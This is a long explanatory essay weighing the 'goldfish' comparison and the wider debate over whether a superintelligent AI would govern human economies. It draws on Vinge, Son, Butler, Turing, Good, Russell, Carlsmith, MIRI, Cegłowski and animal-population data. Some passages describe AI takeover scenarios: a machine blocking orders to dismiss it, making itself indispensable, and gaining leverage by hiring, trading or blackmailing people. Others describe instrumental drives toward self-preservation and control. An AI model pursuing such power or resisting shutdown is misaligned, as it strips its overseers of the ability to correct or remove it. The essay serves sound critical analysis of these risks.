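# Would a superintelligent machine govern human economies? The goldfish comparison and the debate over rule by AI

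## The question and where the goldfish comparison comes from

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but scientists, novelists and investors have long argued about what would happen if someone did. Many of them have compared the gap between the machine and humans to the gap between humans and some animal, lately a goldfish. The comparison can concern understanding (we could not follow what the machine was doing), power (we could not stop it), or both. People draw opposite conclusions from it about economic and political life. Some expect the machine to run our affairs, as an owner decides when the fish eat and how much water they get. Others expect it to ignore our affairs, as most people ignore what goes on in a pond.

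The definition covers only ability. A machine could meet it without aiming to run anything or having authority over a single bank account. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), where he described a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition is stricter than the economic question requires. A machine that beat every economist, banker and finance minister at their own work would raise the same question even if it wrote poor poetry.

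It also matters how the machine is cleverer. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, separated two cases. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster. He supposed that people held prisoner by masters who thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoners' time. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The goldfish comparison fits only the strong kind. A team of economists who did a century of work every afternoon would be formidable, but other economists could still check their results, given enough time.

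### Four degrees of control

"Controlling the economy" can mean several different arrangements, and the job of setting interest rates is enough to show how they differ. In most countries a central bank sets a short-term interest rate that affects the cost of borrowing generally. When the bank raises it, loans become more expensive, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly, though some people are likely to lose their jobs. Typically a legislature or government gives the bank a goal, such as inflation of 2 per cent a year, and a committee votes on the rate to meet it.

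A superintelligent machine could have any of four levels of power at a central bank. At the lowest level it advises. It forecasts inflation and recommends an interest rate, and the committee votes, perhaps the other way. At the second level the machine decides within rules that humans set. The legislature fixes the 2 per cent inflation goal, and the machine picks the rate each month without a vote. This is a large delegation, but people have still chosen what the rate is for, and they can change the goal or give the job back to a committee. At the third level the machine sets the rules themselves. It chooses the goal, or replaces inflation goals with something else, and decides how much unemployment to accept in exchange for stable prices. The legislature could still dismiss it. At the highest level a vote to dismiss the machine has no effect, either because the machine blocks the order or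 because people can no longer keep the payment system going without it.

To govern an economy is to have the final say over its rules and the use of its resources. By this definition, a machine governs only if it sets the rules or if nobody can remove it. If it advises humans or makes decisions within their rules, humans still govern, with better tools than they had before. A legislature that can dismiss the machine has a chance to undo a mistake, but a machine that sets the rules still governs until it is dismissed, just as an elected government governs until voters remove it.

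In practice the boundaries are soft. If a committee has followed the machine's advice at two hundred meetings in a row and no longer employs anyone who could prepare an alternative, the machine is in fact deciding, even though its legal role is only to advise. Vinge imagined something similar at the other end of the scale. One of the best outcomes he could hope for was that humans who had not enhanced their own minds would be treated benignly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". A legal right to switch the machine off therefore settles little unless we know whether anybody is still in a position to use it.

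### Vinge's goldfish: a claim about understanding

Vinge gave the fullest version of his goldfish example in an interview for *The Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, a podcast that Wired.com carried in March 2012. The podcast's hosts reprinted the text in the science fiction magazine Lightspeed as *Vernor Vinge*. He was explaining how he had come to use the term "singularity" at a conference on artificial intelligence in 1982. He said that earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected but that people could understand afterwards. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, he would come up to speed "in a day or two" and probably enjoy himself, but no explanation would help a goldfish understand it. Vinge held that a world with superhuman minds in it would be as incomprehensible to us as our world is to a goldfish.

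The example works because a patient guide can give Twain the information he lacks, whereas the goldfish lacks the capacity to hold it. The dispute is about whether humans are in Twain's position or the goldfish's with respect to a superintelligence. The example illustrates Vinge's answer but gives no reason for it.

Vinge's claim does not directly imply that the machine would rule, either. Goldfish understand nothing of the bond market, yet it does not govern them. But the claim does matter for oversight. If no human could follow the machine's reasons for a rate of 4 per cent instead of 5, a legislature that wanted to revise the machine's instructions would have to do so with only a partial understanding of how they worked, and the difference between deciding within human rules and setting the rules would begin to disappear. People could still see whether prices rose by 2 per cent or by 9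 without knowing how the machine chose the rate.

Vinge had used the goldfish comparison before, with a qualification that others tend to omit when they repeat it. In a March 2008 interview, which David Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon, but that the point might be moot if humans became smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that someone taking part in the change would find it smooth and perfectly intelligible, and that he, Moravec, intended to take part. The comparison therefore applies to people who stay as they are while the machines improve. Vinge thought a slow transition would probably let people benefit from the technology as it came. He thought a very fast one, over a hundred hours or so, was frightening and more plausible than most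 of his friends believed.

Vinge also wrote about power, but he used other animals for that and kept the goldfish for his point about understanding. In the 1993 essay he wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He also named human extinction as one possible outcome, suggested that it might not be the most frightening one, and invited readers to think about the different ways people treat animals. Wired interviewed him in 1995 under a headline about his belief that machines were about to rule humans as humans have ruled the animal kingdom, according to the database of early internet predictions at Elon University.

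### Son's goldfish: a claim about rank

Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has done the most to connect the goldfish with questions of rank. He is also one of the largest investors in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, put SoftBank's total investment at $64.6 billion, for roughly 13 per cent of the company. Son's forecasts are good evidence of what the comparison means to people who use it, but this investment gives him a reason to describe the technology as enormous and unavoidable, so they are poor evidence that it will be either.

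The goldfish comparison originally ranked people against other people. At SoftBank's conference in October 2023, Son asked his audience, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" According to Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023), he was referring to people who refuse to use AI, who would fall as far behind its users as apes are behind humans. Anyone could avoid this by adopting AI.

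By December 2025, Son was applying the comparison to all humans. Meeting South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul, he said that "we will become fish" while AI took the place that humans have now, with a gap in intelligence that he put at 10,000 to one. According to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, he also compared the relationship to the one between people and their pets, whom he said we try to make happy and live with in peace. He told Lee not to worry, because a superintelligence does not eat protein and would have no need to eat us. That rules out one motive for harming humans but does not address any others. Lee, who had promised to make his country an AI powerhouse, laughed and said that he was now "a bit concerned".

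On the scale from the interest-rate example, a pet is at the top. The fish does not write the rules of the bowl and has no procedure for replacing its owner. Yet on 24 June 2026 Son described something much nearer the bottom. He told SoftBank's shareholders that superintelligence "won't be replacing humans" and called it a tool, a colleague and a partner that would help humans to evolve, as reported in Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an 'Insult,' Delays Retiring*. Three weeks later, on 14 July, he told SoftBank's annual conference that the age of humans as the highest form of life on earth "will end", for better or worse, and that nobody could stop it. According to the account in AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026), he described a society in 2040 in which 100 trillion AI agents, programs that pursue tasks on their own, make decisions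 and deal with one another. He said AI revenue might by then make up 20 per cent of the world's output, but did not explain how he had arrived at the figure.

Strictly speaking, the June and July remarks are compatible. Humans could keep their homes, their work and their numbers and still lose first place, as Son's pets have. Son also said in July that people must evolve together with the agents instead of rejecting them, according to JawaPos' *SoftBank Ramal 100 Triliun Agen AI dan 1 Miliar Robot Humanoid* (2026), an Indonesian account based on the Kyodo news agency. That is close to what he had told the shareholders. The word "tool" is harder to reconcile, because a tool has a user who decides what it is for. If 100 trillion agents make their own decisions in a world that no longer centres on humans, somebody has to say who writes the rules for those decisions, and Son has not done so.

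But in Kyoto on 4 October 2026, he warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and said countries would have to build enough trust among themselves to control the threat. Constantin relays Bloomberg's judgement that the remark was out of character. Because it ran against his commercial interest, it probably deserves more weight than his promises. It also assumes a different world from the one he described to Lee. If superintelligence can fall into the wrong hands, then people can control it, and the ruler to fear is a person or state that governs by means of the machine. In the goldfish comparison, the machine is the owner and no person controls it.

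### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea that machines might keep people as people keep animals is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". He predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and he expected people to live better as domestic animals than they did in their wild state.

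Butler, unlike Son, gave a reason for the good treatment. He argued that we are kind to horses and sheep on the whole because we depend on them. If every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped at the same time, the loss of human life would be fearful. Machines would depend on humans in the same way, for fuel, for repair, and above all for making more machines. He recognised that this argument holds only until machines can reproduce without us, and that people have an interest in giving them that ability, but he thought the prospect very remote. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2026, Son said he believed SoftBank was the first in the world to have robots manufacturing robots at scale. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) reports the claim without further details. Robots on an assembly line still need people to build the factory, mine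 the metal and supply the power. But engineers are working to remove this kind of dependence, and if Butler's reason is the right one, the good treatment would end once machines no longer needed us.

The letter closes by calling for war to the death against every machine. Butler added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, but his last point is serious. He was describing people who, without being conquered, come to depend on machines so much that they cannot remove them.

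Turing took up the thought in a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, which survives as *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). Most of it concerns how one might build a machine that learns from experience, with a schoolmaster to teach it and two keys to signal pleasure and pain. Only in the closing lines does Turing turn to the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage "therefore" we should expect them to take control, as Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave grounds for expecting machines to become cleverer than people, but he did not explain why they would want control or how they would get it. He may have thought the step obvious, or he may have meant the ending playfully.

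Good's paper opens hopefully, with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI, Barrat notes that many who quote this passage leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's machine would therefore be an adviser, even on its own supervision. A central bank that used one, for example, would ask it how often it should be audited.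 Good also thought that such machines would create social problems, but might be able to solve them, along with those that humans had made. He later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, according to his longtime assistant, whom Barrat interviewed after Good's death.

None of these writers had a superintelligent machine to observe, and their predicted dates are a reason for caution about their forecasts. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

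### Four questions in one picture

People who hear that we would be goldfish to a superintelligence tend to accept several claims at once. A goldfish's owner is able to run the tank, does run it, usually means well, and needs nobody's permission. With a machine and an economy, some of these could be true without the others.

The first question is whether a superintelligent machine could govern an economy. Being smarter than every economist does not settle this, because setting rates, prices and budgets for millions of people takes knowledge that those people hold and may not report. The second is whether it would govern. A machine that could do the job superbly might never seek it, while people might press the job on a machine that is only fairly good at it, as the committee did in its two hundred meetings. The third is how it would treat the people in its economy. Butler based his answer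 on mutual need and Son based his on the goodwill of pet owners, but intelligence does not imply either. The fourth is whether it should govern, even if it could, would, and treated everyone well. Facts about the machine's abilities are not enough to answer this, because someone may accept that a goldfish lives better in clean water than in a ditch and still deny that anybody ought to keep human beings on those terms.

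## The argument from animals and how well it holds

Behind the picture of the fish tank is an argument about animals in general, which people who use the picture rarely write out. It has five steps:

1. Humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence as humans exceed other animals.
3. So a superintelligence would have the same kind of power over humans.
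4. Humans use their power over animals with little regard for the animals.
5. So a superintelligence would use its power with little regard for humans.

Steps 1 to 3 are about whether a superintelligence would have power over people, and steps 4 and 5 are about how it would treat them. Either half can be wrong even if the other is right. Masayoshi Son accepts the first half but rejects the second, since the fish he described to President Lee have a kind owner. Someone else might expect a superintelligence not to care about people, but doubt that it would gain power over them.

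The half of the argument about treatment is weaker. People eat some animals and dote on others because of human appetites and affections, so how we treat animals is evidence of how a machine would treat us only if the machine has similar motives. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a review of the debate for policymakers, found that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the hostile robots of film and describe indifference as the danger instead. A machine could be indifferent to people without disliking them, but saying that it would be is also a claim about its goals, and nothing in the first three steps supports that claim.

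### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The best-known versions of the argument use apes, which are better evidence than goldfish. People outperform goldfish at nearly everything, so that comparison cannot show which human advantage matters. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends on human decisions. Since strength cannot explain this, intelligence is the obvious candidate.

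The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example in a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, which Mike Brock quotes in his newsletter, Notes from the Circus. Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for our power over other animals, and that more intelligent machines "could be very powerful relative to us". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this worry the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human line by accident, and gorillas now depend on what humans allow. Russell asked whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside substantially more intelligent machines. He thought they might, and spent much of the book on how to design machines that would defer to human preferences.

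Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called his 2020 version the second species argument. He argued that machines would gain control of humanity's future under three conditions that the bare animal comparison leaves out: they are much more intelligent than people, they act as autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, and their goals conflict with ours. His argument is better than the bare comparison because it relies on the claim that the machines would be misaligned, meaning that their goals would differ from those their makers intended, rather than on how humans treat animals. Researchers can investigate that claim by studying how engineers train machines.

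Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called the reasoning from apes suggestive but far from airtight, although he shares the worry behind it. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. This is a serious problem for step 1. If power simply grew with the gap in intelligence, chimpanzees should have some authority over mice, and they have almost none.

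One way to repair step 1 is to suppose that humans crossed a threshold, perhaps with language, beyond which a species can store what it learns and act in large groups. Eden quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who attributed our lead over the other apes to a "tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination". If so, a small advantage can have enormous effects, which favours the argument. But humans would then already be past the threshold that separates us from goldfish. A superintelligence would need some further advantage to gain power over us, and the history of apes is no evidence of how large that advantage would be.

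### Is intelligence one quantity?

Step 2 compares two gaps in intelligence, so it assumes that such gaps have sizes. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski questioned this in *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, published on his website, Idle Words. He argued that we do not know whether a designer could maximise intelligence. Human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, he wrote, and a mind far beyond it might be crippled by despair.

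Brock (2026) put the doubt more technically in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Drawing on the psychologist Joel Michell, he argued that a true quantity is made up of smaller amounts of itself, as two kilograms are made up of one and one. An IQ score instead gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compared this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

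If intelligence can only be ranked, we can say that a superintelligence would rank above humans and humans above goldfish. But we can't yet say that it would be as far above us as we are above goldfish, because a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps.

Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this prevents comparison. Houses also differ in many ways, he notes, and people can still prefer a mansion to a shack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued similarly in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and they did not evolve a separate mental organ for each, so some abilities must be quite general. Brock himself mentions the classic evidence for this in people, Charles Spearman's 1904 finding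 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones.

But a pattern found among schoolchildren may not apply across different kinds of mind. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods to measure it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The economics writer Noah Smith grants that there is no single indisputable measure, but replies in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that a submarine outpaces every fish without paddling any fins.

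Smith's reply suggests how to rewrite step 2 without any scale of intelligence. Carlsmith does this by defining the systems that concern him as ones that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. People can test performance at each of these tasks. On this version, a machine could forecast inflation far better than a central bank's staff but be worse than a junior minister at judging how many job losses voters will accept. The question is then which of these two abilities it would need in order to govern.

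### What Son's factor of 10,000 counts

Son based his ratio of 10,000 to one on neuron counts, according to Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Japanese school handout that summarises his October 2023 lecture. He said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human, and that within twenty years AI would be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of goldfish. So in 2023 he was already applying the comparison to all humans, as well as to people who refused to use AI.

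Son uses the figure of 10,000 in different senses. When he compares fish with humans, it is the ratio between the numbers of cells in their brains. But in the same lecture he said that artificial superintelligence would have 10,000 times the combined wisdom of humanity, and nobody has a unit for measuring that. In Seoul, according to an AFP report carried by 24/7 Space News, he said that the machines would be 10,000 times "smarter than us".

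Only the neurons can be counted. Carlsmith gives about 100 billion for a human brain, which would leave a goldfish with about 10 million. That is plausible, but neuron counts for fish are scarce. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports a count for the guppy, which made it only the second fish species with a known number. By its count, the guppy has nearly eight times the 650,000 neurons of *Danionella translucida*, a miniature relative of the goldfish. The count for a young zebrafish below is from *Species-specific sensorimotor noise levels explain saccadic suppression strength differences*, and the one for the crocodile is from What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023).

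| Animal | Neurons | Human neurons for each of the animal's |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish, seven days old | 116,000 | about 860,000 |
| *Danionella translucida*, adult | 650,000 | about 150,000 |
| Guppy | about 5 million | about 20,000 |
| Nile crocodile, 90 kg | 80.5 million | about 1,200 |

Depending on the fish and its age, Son could have had a neuron ratio of 20,000 or of nearly a million. These ratios do not measure power. A swimmer has over a thousand times as many neurons as a crocodile, but the crocodile can still kill him. An African elephant has roughly three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, and elephants do not govern us. Brain weight would give different ratios. What We Owe the Future reports that a 90 kg crocodile's brain is 20 times as heavy as a 92 g crocodile's but has only 1.8 times as many neurons.

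Even where more neurons do bring more ability, ability can grow much more slowly than the number of neurons. The zebrafish researchers estimated that the part of the brain that maps the visual field has about a million neurons in macaques and about 10,000 in young zebrafish, a ratio of 100. If the neurons are spread evenly over a two-dimensional map, the number along each side grows with the square root of the total, so the monkey's vision should be 10 times sharper. The researchers assumed an even spread only for the sake of argument. By the same rule, 10,000 times as many neurons would make vision only 100 times sharper, and nobody knows the corresponding rule for planning or persuasion.

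Son's own account of intelligence undermines his use of the 10,000 figure. He told the same audience that intelligence has two components, hardware (the number of neurons, in a brain) and software (learning), but the figure covers only hardware.

### What a goldfish can learn

Goldfish learn better than their reputation for a few-second memory suggests. In *Small-scale environmental enrichment and exercise enhance learning and spatial memory*, Abreu, Fernandes and colleagues kept some goldfish in enriched surroundings and others in impoverished ones, then tested them in a plus-shaped maze with visual cues in two of its four arms. The fish learned to use the cues over up to 30 sessions, at rates that differed between the groups. The enriched fish also had more cells, on average, in the front part of the brain. The study was exploratory, and it is unclear whether the extra cells explain the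 learning.

In 2022 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel reported that they had taught goldfish to drive. They put each fish in a tank on wheels and tracked it with a camera. When the fish swam against a wall of the tank, the tank rolled in that direction. The fish learned to steer across a room to a coloured target to get food. Other fish have some grasp of quantity. *The Sense of Number in Fish* reviews the evidence, most of it from zebrafish. Biologists have not yet worked out the neural circuits involved.

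None of this suggests that a goldfish could understand the bond market, so Vinge's claim about understanding stands. But the biology does count against the idea of a single ladder with goldfish a few rungs below people. Givon, Ophir and colleagues surveyed the cells of the goldfish forebrain and compared them with those of the mouse. The supporting cells had changed little in the 450 million years since the two lines separated, but the neurons had diversified. A goldfish is a successful animal of a different kind, and its brain is not simply a human brain with most of the neurons missing. People and a superintelligence might also differ in kind, but they would probably start with something in common that people and goldfish don't share, since engineers train today's models largely on human writing.

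### Individual minds, numbers and culture

Much of what people call human intelligence is in libraries, schools and supply chains. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In Cegłowski's example, the American television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, the castaways never manage to build a boat, even though one of them is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts. Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would take centuries to make microchips again. If he is right, step 1 attributes to individual minds abilities that depend on civilisation, and a lone superintelligence would be limited in the same way.

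MIRI replied that a machine need not be alone. Anyone with enough hardware could copy it, and what one copy learned could pass quickly to the rest, so a single rack of computers might hold several villages' worth of minds as capable as Einstein's. By MIRI's arithmetic, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 250 days a year sees 100,000 in a twenty-year career. MIRI estimated that Britain's National Health Service sees about that many every 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from one year of its records would have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of one doctor's practice.

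On this reply, step 1 is wrong in its simple form, because power comes from numbers and shared knowledge, but machines could have more of both. That seems right about knowledge, because a machine, unlike a goldfish, can read what people have written. The reply is less convincing about everything else that the castaways lacked. A machine with a perfect description of a chip factory would still not have the factory, and the people who run one know things that they have never written down. A superintelligence would need to use existing factories, power stations and ports, at least at first, and people control those.

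Carlsmith applies the same point to organisations. The most powerful human actors have always been groups, such as countries and companies, and machines could form groups too. A company today is more capable than any of its employees in some respects, but human abilities limit it and human values guide it. A company made up only of machines would have neither constraint.

### Cats, emus and getting one's way

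Even a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee obedience. Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat, Cegłowski told his audience, but if the cat did not want to get into its carrier, he could not make it. An early superintelligence would be in a similar position, because it would be a program on a server that could get what it wanted only by talking. Einstein, who was able-bodied and, by Cegłowski's account, rather burly, would have had to get the cat into the carrier by force, and his intelligence would not have helped. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns on trucks, but the emus scattered and outlasted the campaign.

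MIRI answered that a program does not need a body if it has an internet connection. It could trade shares, rent computers and hire people, including someone to put a cat in a carrier. Humans are also easier to influence with words than cats are, since they respond to offers, arguments and blackmail. As for the emus, the side that learns gains an advantage over repeated encounters. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

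MIRI has the stronger argument in the exchange about bodies. An employer can't talk a cat into a carrier but can get hundreds of people into an office every morning by paying them. But the abilities that make people easy to hire also let them share information, go on strike, pass laws and cut off the electricity, which cats and emus never do. MIRI gives this point little weight in its answer.

Both sides also overlook the difference between defeating a population and governing it. The emus survived but gained no say in Australian farm policy, so their victory is poor evidence that the weaker side keeps control. Exterminating emus would also be much easier than getting them to grow wheat. Governing an economy requires millions of people to turn up, invest, repair things and report honestly every day, so a machine might be able to defeat humanity and still be unable to run its economy.

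### When the weaker party builds the stronger

Humans design, train and supply machines, but goldfish did none of this for humans. Carlsmith considers this the most important weakness in the comparison, because humans will be able to control much of the process that produces intelligent machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer the evolution that produced us.

This affects both halves of the argument. On treatment, the machine's goals need not be an accident, since a central bank could test a machine on fifty years of past data, reject it, and order another. On power, the machine begins with whatever access people give it, and it runs on hardware they own and electricity they can withhold. Butler saw in 1863 that this kind of dependence protects the weaker party only while it lasts.

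The value of this advantage depends on how well the makers use it. Cegłowski saw no prospect of writing human ethics into a machine correctly at the first attempt, because "we can't even build a secure webcam." MIRI agreed that nobody should try, and recommended building machines that have limited tasks and that people can correct. Carlsmith finds the analogy between evolution and the training of today's AI sobering. Evolution selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Engineers who select a program for good results may likewise get one that pursues a different goal, although, unlike evolution, they can look for the problem.

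### Brock's objection

In September 2026 Brock complained in Notes from the Circus about podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the animal. He wanted hosts to ask which of the animal's properties the guest was attributing to the software, and how anyone had established them. He thinks the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without explaining its cause. In his account, guests move from software being better at a task to its being generally smarter, then to its being able to pursue a future of its own choosing, and finally to human extinction, using the word "smarter" to cover several separate claims. He says a proper argument would identify what the machine can do and explain how that becomes power over people who may resist.

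He makes an exception for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find resources, self-preservation and control useful. That argument does not depend on the machine being frightened or ambitious, and he grants that it deserves an answer. But it assumes the system already has a goal. It does not establish that any particular model has a stable goal or could defeat every attempt to restrain it.

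The best reply is that the comparison was meant only to show a possibility. The example of gorillas shows that one species' fate can come to depend on another without a war or a plan, and without the dependent species understanding what has happened. This refutes the belief that only a malicious enemy could take the future out of human hands. How it would happen with machines has to be argued separately. Bostrom said only "could", and Carlsmith uses the apes just to set the scene. Carlsmith's main argument has six premises, which run from whether people will be able to build such systems to whether losing control of them would be a catastrophe, and he mentions no animals in any of them.

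This reply defends Bostrom but does little for Son, because "we will become fish" is a forecast, and someone who uses the comparison to show a possibility cannot also use it to make a forecast. Brock's objection therefore succeeds against many people who use the comparison in public, but not against its most careful version.

### Ants, pets, tigers, children and mothers

If the comparison can only illustrate a possibility, the choice of animal matters a good deal, because each choice involves an assumption about how the stronger party behaves.

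| Comparison | What decides how humans fare | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | Whether we are in the way | The machine has large projects and no interest in us |
| Pets | The owner's affection | The machine gets something from keeping us |
| A tiger in the house | Whether we can restrain it | We choose whether to let it in |
| Children | A guardian's view of what is good for us | The machine cares how our lives go |
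| Mother and baby | An instinct to respond to need | Engineers can build care that lasts |

The ant comparison fits the fear that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans. A builder has no ill will toward the ants under a foundation but does not consult them. Whether ants are too weak to bargain or merely unable to talk is a question for economists. The pet comparison needs a more specific motive, since people keep goldfish because they enjoy looking at them. Son has not explained what a superintelligence would enjoy about us.

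Smith compares a superintelligent machine to a pet tiger, with humans as its owners. When his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, it occurred to him that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, and he thinks we are about to break that rule by keeping something more intelligent than we are. The comparison vividly shows the danger without assuming malice. But tigers are dangerous because of their strength, and people have still decided their fate for centuries, so a tiger is an odd choice for a warning about intelligence.

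In the comparison with children, either humans or the machine could be the child. If we are the children, the machine resembles a guardian, and guardians usually justify their authority by the fact that children grow up. People who had not enhanced their own minds would never grow up in this sense, so the guardianship would have no natural end. Moravec preferred to see the machines as the children, and called his 1988 book about future machines *Mind Children*. This version fits better in one respect, since parents shape their children and later have to rely on their goodwill. But a machine would inherit only what its training gave it, without the human nature that children have before their parents teach them anything.

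At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which the less intelligent party is in control. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern AI possible, urged researchers to build something like maternal instinct into AI, but admitted that he did not know how to do it technically. Evolution gave mothers that instinct because their babies carry their genes, and a machine would have no such stake in us.

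Hinton's proposal addresses how a superintelligence would treat us, but the machine would still govern even if the engineers succeeded. A baby has real but narrow control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it does not decide where the family lives, what work she does or how she spends the household's money. In the terms of the interest-rate example, the mother sets the rules and the baby cannot dismiss her.

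## How stronger parties have treated weaker ones

All these comparisons rely on how people have treated animals, and biologists and historians have recorded a good deal of that. Their evidence is observational. Species were not assigned at random to powerful or weak neighbours, so we can see what happened to each one but have to argue about why.

Humans do not govern most animals. They ignore most species and displace many. They farm a few, put a few to work, keep some as pets and protect some others. Farming and pet-keeping come closest to Son's goldfish comparison, but they involve a tiny share of the world's species.

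### Ignored or pushed aside

Anyone who meant to manage a population would start by counting it, but humans have not counted the populations of most species. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that researchers estimating the total weight of wild mammals had population totals for only about 6 per cent of land mammal species, including the ones that make up most of the weight, and used a statistical model for the others. Birds are even harder to count. One study estimated that there are 50 billion wild birds, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion.

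Wild animals can lose their habitat to people who ignore them. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. The human and domesticated total has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has more than halved. The early figures rest on limited data, but no plausible correction would change the overall trend. The Weizmann Institute of Science, the lead author's employer, puts the wild total at 60 million tonnes today. By weight, 59 per cent of the world's mammals are now livestock and pets, 36 per cent are humans and 5 per cent are wild.

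The best-known measure of more recent change is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with the conservation organisation WWF. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73 per cent in monitored vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that the index is a weighted geometric mean of the changes in separate populations. Newspapers are therefore wrong when they report, as they often do, that 73 per cent of all wildlife has been lost. Suppose, leaving the weights aside, that one population grows from 1,000 animals to 1,100 while another falls from 1,000 to 66. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.066, and the square root of their product is about 0.27. The index would show a decline of 73 per cent, although the total number of animals fell by only 42 per cent. In the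 real data, half of the 35,803 populations declined, 43 per cent grew and 7 per cent were stable.

Habitat loss is the most commonly reported threat to wildlife populations, and farming is its largest single cause, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026). A superintelligence that ignored us, as a builder ignores ants, would therefore leave us safe only if it also wanted little of the land, water and energy we use.

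### Farmed and put to work

Cattle make up 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Being useful to humans made cattle very numerous, but their numbers don't measure how they live. A dairy farmer decides what a cow eats, when she breeds and when she dies. Farmers govern cattle because they want milk and meat. Nobody controls the lives of elk so closely, though elk are not obviously cleverer or duller than cows.

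Horses and mules were closer to workers, and farms in the United States largely stopped using them within forty years. Southeast AgNet (2026), citing the Department of Agriculture, reports that their number on farms fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 4.1 million in 1954, while the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, a page on a hobby site, gives just over 3 million animals for 1960.

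Horses fell in price as well as in number. Horses alone peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, according to *1938* (2013), a blog page of farm statistics. An average horse was worth $105.85 in 1910–14 and $84.40 at the start of 1939, although consumer prices had risen overall in between.

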